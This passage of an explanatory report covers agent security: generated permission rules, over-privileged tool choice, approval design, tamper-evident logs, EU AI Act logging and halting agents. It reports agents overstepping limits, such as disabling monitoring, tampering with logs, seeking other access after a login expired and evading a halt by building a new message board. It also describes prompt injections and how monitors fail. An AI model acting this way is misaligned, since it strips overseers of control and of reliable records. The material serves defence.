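Tsai and Bagdasarian tested generated rules on an agent doing 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no restrictions and 12.0 with the generated rules. With a fixed ban on all changes, it completed none. With a fixed ban on deletion alone, it completed 12.2, but it still forwarded security reports when a planted email contained instructions to do so. The generated rules blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, in which case the user might well have wanted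 the reports forwarded.

Progent also generates rules from the request, but can change them during the task.

1. A model writes the first set of rules from the request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the rules may need to change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, so an injected instruction can't affect the decision.
3. If a change may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
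4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, compares the two sets. If the old rules allow the calls in A and the new rules allow the calls in A′, the change takes effect automatically only when A′ ⊆ A.
5. Any other change would allow something new, so it needs approval.

The solver can compare the rules because they are all written in one restricted language. General OAuth requests have no equivalent language. The solver can show that new rules are narrower than old ones, but not that the first set was right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies this as the gap in existing systems of this kind, which typically have a model translate the request into rules and don't verify the translation.

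Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted prompt injections. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the approver in that test accepted every expansion. The first set of rules alone reduced it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

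Those tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Sharma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack no longer works on their agent even without a defence, so a low attack rate is weak evidence that a defence works. They instead tested each defence on calls that the agent had not made. From 97 tasks they built 10,471 tests, most of them calls that the task didn't need. An unnecessary but harmless read counted 1 towards the score, and an irreversible payment counted 27.

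The table gives their results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. AC4A and Progent use rules written by a model. CaMeL has a model write a program for the task and tracks where each piece of data came from. In Permission Assistant and Claude Code's auto mode, a model judges each call.

| System | Unneeded access left open, weighted by harm | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
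|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 35.5% | 100% | No figure |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | No figure | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |

The last four are too close to rank by the access they left open, but they differ greatly in how many tasks they prevented. AC4A and Progent left about the same amount open, but AC4A prevented a third of the tasks and Progent prevented none. On the rent task, Progent allowed the correct payment of 1,200 and would also have allowed 12,000, while CaMeL refused both. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what each task needs, since the benchmark's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels.

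### Agents that choose the stronger tool

Even good rules may leave an agent with several ways to do the same thing. Suppose it has to record that an employee has a new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools could do the job, but the ordinary ones sometimes failed with a temporary error. Six models used a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in over 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

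Models were more likely to choose a powerful tool after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. All eleven models are older than the current leading models, which may choose better. Still, Microsoft's agent behaved similarly when its GitHub login expired and it looked for another way in.

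Labelling tools by how powerful they are helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added such a label to each tool's description. This reduced premature use of the stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while a note of the same length about response times did not reduce it. On most models, though, the label mainly delayed use of the stronger tools until the ordinary ones had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

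If a task doesn't need direct access to the employee database, the company should withhold that access instead of relying on the agent not to use it.

### The same command, routine or disastrous

The rules so far concern what an agent may call and with what inputs. They can't always separate a good action from a bad one, because the difference can depend on what has already happened. For example, paying an approved invoice is routine, but repeating the same command an hour later would mistakenly pay it twice. A rule that prevents this has to check the payment record.

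Microsoft proposes to judge three things together before a change goes ahead.

- The operation matters because restarting a virtual machine is usually less serious than deallocating it.
- The target might be a disposable test machine or one that customers depend on.
- The evidence might be a confirmed fault, or a check that is missing or that the agent has imagined.

A guard outside the agent's reasoning would score each action on all three. Low-risk actions with current evidence would proceed, and actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would wait for a person. This guard could have stopped the agent that shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks.

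That works only if the guard gets its evidence from a source other than the agent, because the agent might have described the shutdown as safe. The guard would need the results of the five checks, and the times they ran, from the systems that ran them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes the related point that systems checking each tool call can permit a call after the evidence for it has gone out of date.

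Microsoft is still building this. Its current rule allows reads, holds writes for approval and blocks deletes. The rule is easy to understand, and software can enforce it without judging risk. But it treats restarting a test machine the same as shutting down a customer's database. It also treats reads as harmless, although OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone.

### How much approval people can give

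Reviewing an agent's permission requests takes attention, and Claude Code's users gave each request less of it as the number grew. They approved 93% of requests, which doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine. The important measure is how many of the harmful requests they approved, and that can't be worked out from the overall approval rate.

Some designs prompt the user each time they fail to predict something a task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAUTH, a system that works out which operations a request implies and opens a permission dialog for anything else. If the request was vague, the user has to supply the missing permissions one dialog at a time.

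Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. It helps most when the agent's actions stay inside the sandbox, but it doesn't help with the invoice agent's payments, which have to go outside it.

Automatic classifiers can cover some of those actions too. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow tool calls without asking the user. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12, 2026. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, it refused at most 2.5% of the calls an agent was entitled to make for its task, but it left open almost as much unneeded access as a simple list of permitted tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic result in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, or about nine.

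The results for auto mode need some caution because they depend on how the agent was prompted. To make the agent propose each call, Sharma and colleagues put the call in its system prompt. When they put it in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. That is reasonable if the user meant to ask for the action, but it gives little protection to a user tricked into pasting a harmful prompt.

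### Letting a second model decide

The argument for a second model is that it can interpret cases for which nobody wrote a rule, and repetition doesn't make it less careful. It may not need to be very capable. Noyan's permission predictor has 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet it nearly matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on a combined measure of accuracy (0.881 against 0.886). It granted fewer unnecessary permissions than Haiku but withheld more necessary ones. It reads only the task description, so text that the agent encounters later can't influence it, although an attacker who can alter the description still can.

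One argument against using a model to supervise an agent is that its answers can be inconsistent. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests with identical inputs, the defences gave the same answer only 91–98% of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need just one favourable answer. A model that reads untrusted text is also open to prompt injection, like the agent it supervises.

Models are also poor at judging who has authorised what, even when they have the relevant information. *SudoBench* (2026) tests them on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. In its tests of injected instructions, labels showing where each piece of text came from raised the share of pairs that models handled correctly from 6.2% to 49.6%. With the labels, they refused 91.2% of the unauthorised requests but carried out only 58.0% of the authorised ones, so a model approving requests at those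 rates would stop most attacks but also block a good deal of ordinary work.

OpenAI advises that a review model can flag concerns and recommend escalation, but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A review model is therefore most useful inside fixed limits. With a €5,000 payment ceiling, for example, it can refuse a payment of €1,840 or send it to a manager, but it can't raise the ceiling. Its mistakes then lead to either unnecessary questions or a bad payment below the ceiling.

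### What the invoice agent may do

Most of the invoice agent's work needs no new decision, because a manager has already approved the invoice. Whether the other steps need one depends on what they would change.

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice, purchase order and vendor record | Runs freely |
| Pay €1,840 to the account on file for an approved invoice | Runs under the manager's existing approval |
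| Pay more than the purchase order allows | Needs a new grant from the manager |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Needs a new grant from someone who has phoned the supplier on a known number |
| Renew the document-signing subscription | Needs a new grant from someone who can sign contracts |
| Delete a vendor record | Blocked |

Suppose the agent handles forty invoices in a day and three of them raise one of these questions. Each invoice involves a payment and an entry in the accounts, so if every write needed approval, somebody would have to answer at least 80 requests. At 30 seconds each, that would take 40 minutes, and few people would still be reading the requests by the sixtieth. If only the three invoices needed approval, spending five minutes on each would take 15 minutes and leave time to phone a supplier.

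The approver also needs the right information. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The message "Allow payment of €400?" would omit the important part of the renewal. A better request would show the following (some details are invented).

- The payment starts a three-year contract that costs €1,200 in total.
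- The money goes to the supplier's usual bank account.
- No employee asked for the renewal. The agent proposed it after reading a reminder from the supplier.
- The current subscription ends on Friday, and the company can't cancel the new one early.

Software outside the agent should take the amount and the bank account from the actual request and the vendor record. The agent can add its reasons, but the approver should see them separately, since a misled agent will describe the renewal misleadingly. The contract's length and cancellation terms may appear only in the supplier's message, in which case the approver needs a link to the contract itself.

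The approval should cover only what the approver saw. If the price rises to €450, the payment service should refuse the payment until someone approves the new amount. OpenAI also advises companies to prefer time-limited grants and to reassess the task after each approved exception. Permission to renew this subscription should therefore expire once it is renewed, so that the next contract needs its own approval.

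## Action logs that people can read

Suppose someone approves the document-signing renewal, and a year later an accountant asks who committed the company to a three-year contract. The action log should show who did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can answer such questions with confidence about most deployed agents, even when the company collects a lot of data about those agents.

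### Traces, reasoning and enforcement records

People use the word "log" for at least three kinds of record.

| Record | What writes it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging trace | The harness | What the model received and which tool calls it requested | Whether the affected system carried out the request |
| Account of reasoning | The model | That the model produced this text | Whether the text explains why the agent acted |
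| Enforcement record | The component that allows or refuses the request | Which request arrived, with which credential, and what the component decided | Why the agent made the request, and anything that took another path |

Developers use debugging traces to find out why an agent stalled or gave a poor answer. These traces often omit retries, approvals and handovers between agents. The agent may also be able to alter the traces if the harness runs on the same machine as the agent's code.

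Researchers disagree about whether logs should include the model's reasoning. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in guidance on managing the risks of agents, advise developers to record it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their logging system. They object that reasoning text varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The reasoning can still be a useful clue, but it is poor evidence of what happened, as Claude's mistaken claims about a simulation showed.

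An enforcement record is stronger evidence because the agent doesn't write it, but it won't explain everything. OpenAI recommends combining three sources: access gateway records, which show what the agent attempted and with what authority; machine records, which show the state of the software at the time; and harness records, which show the purpose of the action. An investigator can connect them only if all three contain the same task number.

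### One payment, written twice

The payment service might record the €1,840 payment to the office supplier like this, with invented values and shortened hashes.

```
{"id":"ev-88213", "ts":"2026-11-16T10:02:07.412Z", "src":"payment-service",
 "sub":"manager@example.com", "act":"invoice-agent", "task_id":"pay-0417",
 "token":"tk-5f0c", "exp":"2026-11-16T10:05:00Z", "op":"payment.create",
 "args":{"vendor":"V-2291", "acct":"A-7", "amount":"1840.00", "cur":"EUR",
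 "invoice":"2026-0417"}, "approved_at":"2026-11-16T09:58:31Z",
 "policy":"pay-approved/14", "decision":"allow", "prev":"9c41", "hash":"e07b"}
{"id":"ev-88214", "ts":"2026-11-16T10:02:09.006Z", "src":"payment-service",
 "ref":"ev-88213", "result":"completed", "payment":"P-66102",
 "invoice_status":"paid", "prev":"e07b", "hash":"52d8"}
```

The service logs its decision before it sends the money and logs the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the log contains an allowed payment with no result, so someone reading it knows to check with the bank. If the service wrote only one record, at the end, a payment that went through just before a crash would be missing from the log.

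The readable entry for the same payment answers an accountant's questions in order.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The accounts manager, who approved invoice 2026-0417 at 09:58 |
| Which agent acted? | The invoice agent, on task pay-0417 |
| What did it try to do? | Pay €1,840.00 to the office supplier's account on file |
| Under what authority? | A credential for this invoice only, valid until 10:05 |
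| What was the decision? | The payment service allowed it under version 14 of the rule for approved invoices |
| What changed? | €1,840.00 left the company's account, and the invoice is now marked as paid |
| Where is the raw record? | ev-88213 and ev-88214 |

Ordinary software can fill in this entry from the raw fields with a fixed template, without a language model. The template needs a few lookups, for example to turn vendor V-2291 into a name. The software should save the name used on the day of the payment, because a lookup a year later may return a different one.

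The last row lets a reader check the entry by opening both raw records, recomputing their hashes (short fingerprints of their contents) and comparing the details. If the entry disagrees with the raw records, the raw records take precedence.

The same template works for requests that the payment service refuses. If the agent had tried to renew the subscription without approval, the entry would record the decision as "refused" and the change as "none". OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell a blocked attempt from a completed effect, since only the completed effect needs repair.

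If a payment goes to the wrong account, an investigator also needs to know which document misled the agent. For each action, the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores the proposed action, the rules that software checked, any human approval, the exact command, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of its software and any delegation from another agent. The recorder also keeps a hash of each source, so the investigator can tell whether a document such as an invoice has changed since the agent read it.

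### Five requirements for an audit

Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. They write an auditor's verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c its context, ν the finding that it complied with a rule or violated it, r the chain of responsibility and σ the protection of the record. Each part depends on one of five dimensions. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice agent.

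| Dimension | Part | Auditor's question | How a log could fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | What happened? | It records a payment but not the receiving account |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | In what context? | It omits two refused attempts before the successful one |
| Policy checkability | ν | Did the action follow the rules? | It omits the time of the manager's approval |
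| Responsibility attribution | r | Who was responsible? | It names the payment agent but not the invoice agent that gave it the job |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

For the first dimension, a log must record every action in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that lists all forty of the day's payments but contains only six of the eight fields needed to reconstruct each one covers 100% of the actions and 75% of the required detail. Nian and colleagues measure coverage and detail separately because a log can score well on coverage and badly on detail.

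Lifecycle coverage, which means recording each stage of an action as well as its result, is easy to overlook. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, it looks like an ordinary message. An auditor who can see the blocked attempt would ask whether the agent reworded the email to get around the rule. When a step is missing from the log, it may not have happened, or the software may not have recorded it. Recording the start and end of each step would help auditors distinguish these two cases.

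The most useful result concerns rules that software can check. Let F_π be the set of fields needed to check a rule π against a log L. If one of those fields is missing from every record that could help to decide the rule, then

π(L) = ⊥

which means that the log can't settle whether anyone broke the rule. Suppose the rule is that a manager must approve each invoice before the agent pays it, and the log gives the approver's name but not the time. Every payment then has an approver, but any of the approvals might have come afterwards. Logging another 10,000 payments in the same format would leave 10,000 more that nobody can check.

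Nian and colleagues admit that this isn't a deep result. In practice, it means a company should write down its rules before it chooses what to log. An auditor may still find the approval time elsewhere, perhaps in the manager's email, but would have to investigate each payment by hand. The result covers only rules with exact conditions. A rule such as "Don't disclose anything that could identify a customer" depends on meaning, so no list of logged fields can show whether an agent followed it.

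### Evidence from existing agents

To see how far current software falls short, Nian and colleagues used a scan of six open-source agent projects by Agent Audit, a program that looks for weaknesses in code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

This is weak evidence about logging. The scan looked for security flaws, and a tool that accepts dangerous input can still record every call. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. Some of the projects are research code whose developers had little reason to build an audit trail, such as Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of human behaviour. Nian and colleagues treat the findings as indirect evidence, reasoning that projects that fail basic security checks are unlikely to meet the stricter demands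 of an audit.

Aegis, a program that sits between an agent's model and its tools, checks each call against a policy and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 ms, and no more than 23.1 ms for 99% of calls. A model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so the median delay is less than 1% of the wait. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the agent that made each call but not the full chain of agents that led to it.

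They also tested what an investigator can recover if the logs are lost. As each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to slightly bias its choice of words, and someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its score fell to 21.5–24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but the other methods scored far below that, which suggests that the measure is stricter than whether the right agent was picked.

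Even the better result would not help much with the invoice agent, because the method identifies the author of a text and a bank transfer contains almost no text.

The researchers built all three tools themselves. They have not yet audited a deployed system all the way from the raw records to a verdict, so it remains unclear whether the five dimensions are enough in practice.

### How to detect a changed log

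Companies have reason to protect their logs from both agents and people. Abdollahi and colleagues note that audits after recent escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. People may also want to change a record, especially one that shows they approved an unwise action.

There are three common protections, in increasing order of strength.

- An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones. This depends on the storage system, and someone who gains control of that system may be able to edit an entry without leaving a sign.
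- A hash-chained log includes in each entry the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks the link to the next.
- A signed log adds a digital signature to each entry or group of entries. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key produced it.

A hash function turns any text into a short value, and in practice nobody can find two texts that give the same value. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

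hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where ‖ means joining the two together. The invoice agent's log could then contain this chain.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ev-88213 | The payment service allows €1,840 to the office supplier | 9c41 | e07b |
| ev-88214 | The payment goes through | e07b | 52d8 |
| ev-88215 | The payment service refuses €400 for the renewal | 52d8 | b6f3 |

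If someone changes €1,840 to €1,480, the hash of ev-88213 also changes, say to 3a90. The next record still contains the original hash, e07b, so anyone who checks the chain finds the change.

A careful forger would recompute all three hashes, which is easy because the method is public. An auditor could detect this only with a copy of b6f3 from before the change. Removing the refused renewal by deleting ev-88215 is easier still, because the two remaining records match each other.

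Signatures prevent anyone without the private key from rewriting the chain. But the company usually holds that key, so it could sign a new version of events before showing the log to an outsider. To rule that out, the company has to regularly give its latest hash to somebody else, which is called anchoring.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers on artificial logs of 10,000 events. Their recorder seals every 100 events into a batch with a single combined hash and publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. For each type of attack, they tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

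| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With sealed batches | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry for the same reason that it misses the deletion of ev-88215. Each version of the log was consistent by itself, so only published hashes revealed that there was a second version. These results follow almost entirely from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly.

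The protection adds little overhead. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At the assumed fees, publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

Log entries are easier to alter undetected until the company publishes the hash for their batch. At one entry a second, a batch of 100 fills in under two minutes. An invoice agent that produces one entry a minute would take 100 minutes to fill it, so its company should publish hashes at fixed times or use smaller batches.

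Most companies don't need a blockchain for their action logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service can use that service instead. A public blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. The researchers did not test the alternatives against a blockchain.

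Airlock, which runs the agent and its supervisor on separate machines, treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone. The supervisor's machine sends its records to an append-only ledger elsewhere. It opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has stored a record of that connection, but it lets file accesses go ahead immediately. If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the ledger may be missing the last few seconds of file accesses and some minor network requests, but it will include every new encrypted connection opened before the takeover.

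### Actions that never reach the log

None of these methods can rule out unrecorded actions. If the invoice agent finds a way to pay through the accounting software, and only the payment service keeps a log, the payment goes unrecorded while the chain stays intact and every signature is valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness. Within a batch, it can't reveal an event that someone suppressed before the recorder received it.

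A log is complete only if every path to a side effect passes through a component that records it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to logging, where it is just as hard to achieve as it is for blocking.

Comparing the action log with an independent record can expose some of the log's gaps. If the bank statement lists 41 payments and the action log lists 40, one payment bypassed the log. The accounts department probably compares such figures already. This check works better for payments than for leaks, because reading a confidential file may leave no second record.

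Tamper protection also doesn't ensure that log entries are true. An attacker who controls the recorder can write a false entry, sign it correctly and add it to the chain. Entries from before the takeover are still reliable if someone outside holds their hashes, but later entries are not.

### Reviewing thousands of entries

An agent that processes forty invoices a day and logs twelve entries for each produces about 10,000 entries in a month of 21 working days. Reading them all at ten seconds an entry would take 28 hours, which few companies would pay for.

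Grouping log entries by task reduces each day's 480 entries to forty short histories. It also keeps refused attempts next to the action that eventually succeeded. Ranking the tasks then puts the important ones first, such as those with a refusal, a new bank account, a special approval or an effect that is hard to reverse. The ranking should use fields from the enforcement points, not the agent's description of its work.

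A platform can condense some events before logging them. Airlock records every time the agent creates, renames or deletes a file but combines reads and writes into one record per open file, so unpacking a large archive produces a few records instead of thousands. However, an investigator can no longer see the order of individual reads.

Logs are much easier to search when they record information in separate fields instead of free text. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for a particular policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned just the relevant one. For a question about delegation, the text search returned 13 matches, again with only one relevant. The researchers planted the faults and wrote the searches themselves, and a better text search would have narrowed the gap.

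Language models can summarize a long task history in a paragraph, and OpenAI suggests using agents to help responders reconstruct what happened. A summary of the invoice agent's 480 log entries for the day might read: "The agent paid 39 approved invoices. It also tried to renew a subscription, which the payment service refused (ev-88215)."

But a summary can omit the one line that matters, and the reader can't tell from the summary that it's missing. The log may also contain a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the summary, such as an instruction in a fraudulent invoice to describe the payment as routine.

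1. Ordinary software chooses the events that must appear, such as refusals and new bank accounts, and displays them whether or not the summary mentions them.
2. Each statement in the summary gives the numbers of the records that support it.
3. The model that writes the summary has no tools and can't change the log.
4. A person compares a random sample of summaries with the raw records.

None of this shows that grouped or summarised logs help people find more faults. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured search accuracy and did not involve independent investigators, and Nian and colleagues didn't test human reviewers either. Large reviews can miss things, as happened when Anthropic overlooked a fourth incident in its first search of test transcripts.

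A company could run its own test by planting twenty known faults in a month of copied logs. It would give some reviewers the raw entries, others the grouped version and others the AI summaries, then compare how many faults each set of reviewers found, how many false alarms they raised and how long they took. Without such a test, the company could easily mistake a summary that people like reading for one that helps them find problems.

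Different readers also need different views of the log. Bengio and colleagues describe a simple ledger for the user, layered on top of a secured log for the operator. With this design, the accounts manager could see what the agent did with the invoices she approved, and an auditor could follow the same payments through every system.

### Private data and secrets

A detailed log collects sensitive information from every system the agent uses. The invoice agent's log would contain bank account details, prices and employees' names, and a carelessly designed log might also contain passwords. Bengio and colleagues cite a warning from Google that logs become targets for attack and need their own protection.

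OpenAI recommends that logs keep references and details of decisions but remove or minimise private content. For example, a log can record an invoice's number and hash, while the invoice itself stays in the accounting system under its usual access rules. Hashing gives little protection to short or predictable values such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare the results with the log.

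Secrets must be removed before the software writes an entry, because a tamper-evident log is designed to make later removal difficult. Deleting a password from entry ev-88213 would break the chain, so the company should replace any password that reaches a log.

The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues avoids part of this problem by putting a hash of each event's private content in the chain and storing the content separately, encrypted with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. However, the system derives those keys from a single batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every event in the batch.

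The same arrangement allows deletion, because destroying a key makes the content unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But the batch key can recreate each event's key, so the company has to destroy or replace the batch key, which takes more care than deleting a single entry. The researchers don't claim that this satisfies European privacy law.

Removing data can also make a rule impossible to check. If a company deletes approvers' names, an auditor can no longer tell whether the person who changed a supplier's bank account also approved the payment. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve that check while hiding the names from most readers.

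### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of certain regulated products covered by Annex I. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to a system, monitor it after its release and supervise its operation.

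Article 12 lists the required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. aai-institute's *record keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems.

Bengio and colleagues say regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs. Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tamper evidence, so a plain file that an administrator can edit might satisfy its wording.

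Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activemind.legal's *Article 19*. The Act sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Other laws, including those on personal data, can change the period. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not answer the accountant who asked a year later about the renewal.

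None of these duties applies yet. An EU regulation dated July 8, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

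The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Companies that want to prepare therefore have little official detail to work from.

An agent that only pays approved invoices probably falls outside both annexes, so the Act's logging duties would not apply to it. They probably would apply to an agent that the same company used to screen job applicants.

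## What stopping an agent requires

The company can use an action log to trace how a bad payment happened, but it has to stop the agent to prevent the next one. Stopping an agent can mean at least six things. The table shows what each does and what can go wrong if the invoice agent has already started a payment.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | The harness waits, usually for a person's decision | Actions on parallel branches finish |
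| Cancelling | Somebody asks the task to stop | The task finishes before it checks for the request |
| Ending the process | The operating system closes the agent's program | Other systems complete work they received earlier |
| Revoking credentials | The issuer withdraws the agent's tokens | Services complete requests they have already accepted |
| Fencing | The affected system refuses late actions from the stopped task | Payments that went through before the fence stand |
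| Undoing | Somebody reverses an effect or makes up for it | Part of the effect remains |

### A payment already in the queue

Suppose the agent asks the payment service at 16:00 to pay a €1,840 invoice. The service checks the agent's token, accepts the request and queues the payment for 17:00, when it sends the day's payments to the bank. At 16:10 the manager discovers that the invoice is fraudulent and ends the agent's process. The queue is on the payment service's servers, so the money will still leave at 17:00.

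Revoking the token at 16:15 may not stop the payment either. The service checked the token when it accepted the request and may not check it again. The manager could ask the service to delete the payment, if she knows about it. A fence is more reliable, because the service would check at 17:00 whether the task was still active and refuse to send the money if it wasn't.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case in which the operator receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a queued message still causes the action. The cancellation response alone is little evidence that the action was stopped. In MCP and A2A, the protocols that connect agents to tools and to other agents, cancellation is a request, since a remote service may already have done something it can't undo.

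Even after a local stop, a command reported as aborted can still be running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a test in which pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its side effect in all three attempts. A harness also has to withdraw open approval requests when it stops, or a late click on "Allow" can still run the step.

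Ending processes also does nothing about the ones that start next. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI halted the experiments whose agents were leaving each other notes and wiped the package server. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock: Bounding the Multi-Agent Blast Radius*. (Their Airlock is a different system from the sandbox of the same name.)

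Under OpenAI's guide, a company suspending an agent should stop issuing credentials to it, end its tasks and sessions, pass the revocation on to other systems, and verify that earlier access and delegated work are contained.

### Four promises and six frameworks

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library that supplies the loop and controls such as approval, cancellation and timeouts. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls do what their names suggest. Stopping an agent implies four guarantees.

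1. While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that need approval take place.
2. An action that a person rejects never takes place.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
4. Once the user sees that a run has stopped or timed out, it has no further effects.

No framework has a formal statement of these promises. Khan infers them from the names of the controls, the documentation and common advice to developers. He describes the failures as a mismatch with what operators expect, and leaves each framework's maintainers to decide whether the failures are bugs.

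The tests were small programs that used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each contained one control and a function that wrote a line to a log where a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, then checked when the line appeared and how many times.

| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
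|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes | Reports the timeout late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the six kept every promise that applied to it. The results describe particular releases from 2026, and later versions may differ.

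### Actions beside an approval gate

The most serious failure comes from running steps in parallel. Suppose the model issues two calls in one turn, one to renew the document-signing subscription and one to email the supplier accepting its terms. The framework holds the renewal for the manager's approval, but the email goes out on a parallel branch. By the time the manager rejects the renewal, the supplier already has the company's acceptance.

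All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action failed this way. A faster decision from the manager would not help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that could deliver the decision.

Khan tested for the problem in LangGraph with 1,000 random workflows, each with three to eight steps and one approval gate. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch ran during the pause, nor did any of the 331 due later on other branches. A developer using LangGraph can therefore protect a sensitive action by placing it after the gate, but has to do this for each one.

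Khan then let four models choose the actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs, a sensitive action took place during the pause.

| Model | Runs in which the action took place during the pause |
|---|---|
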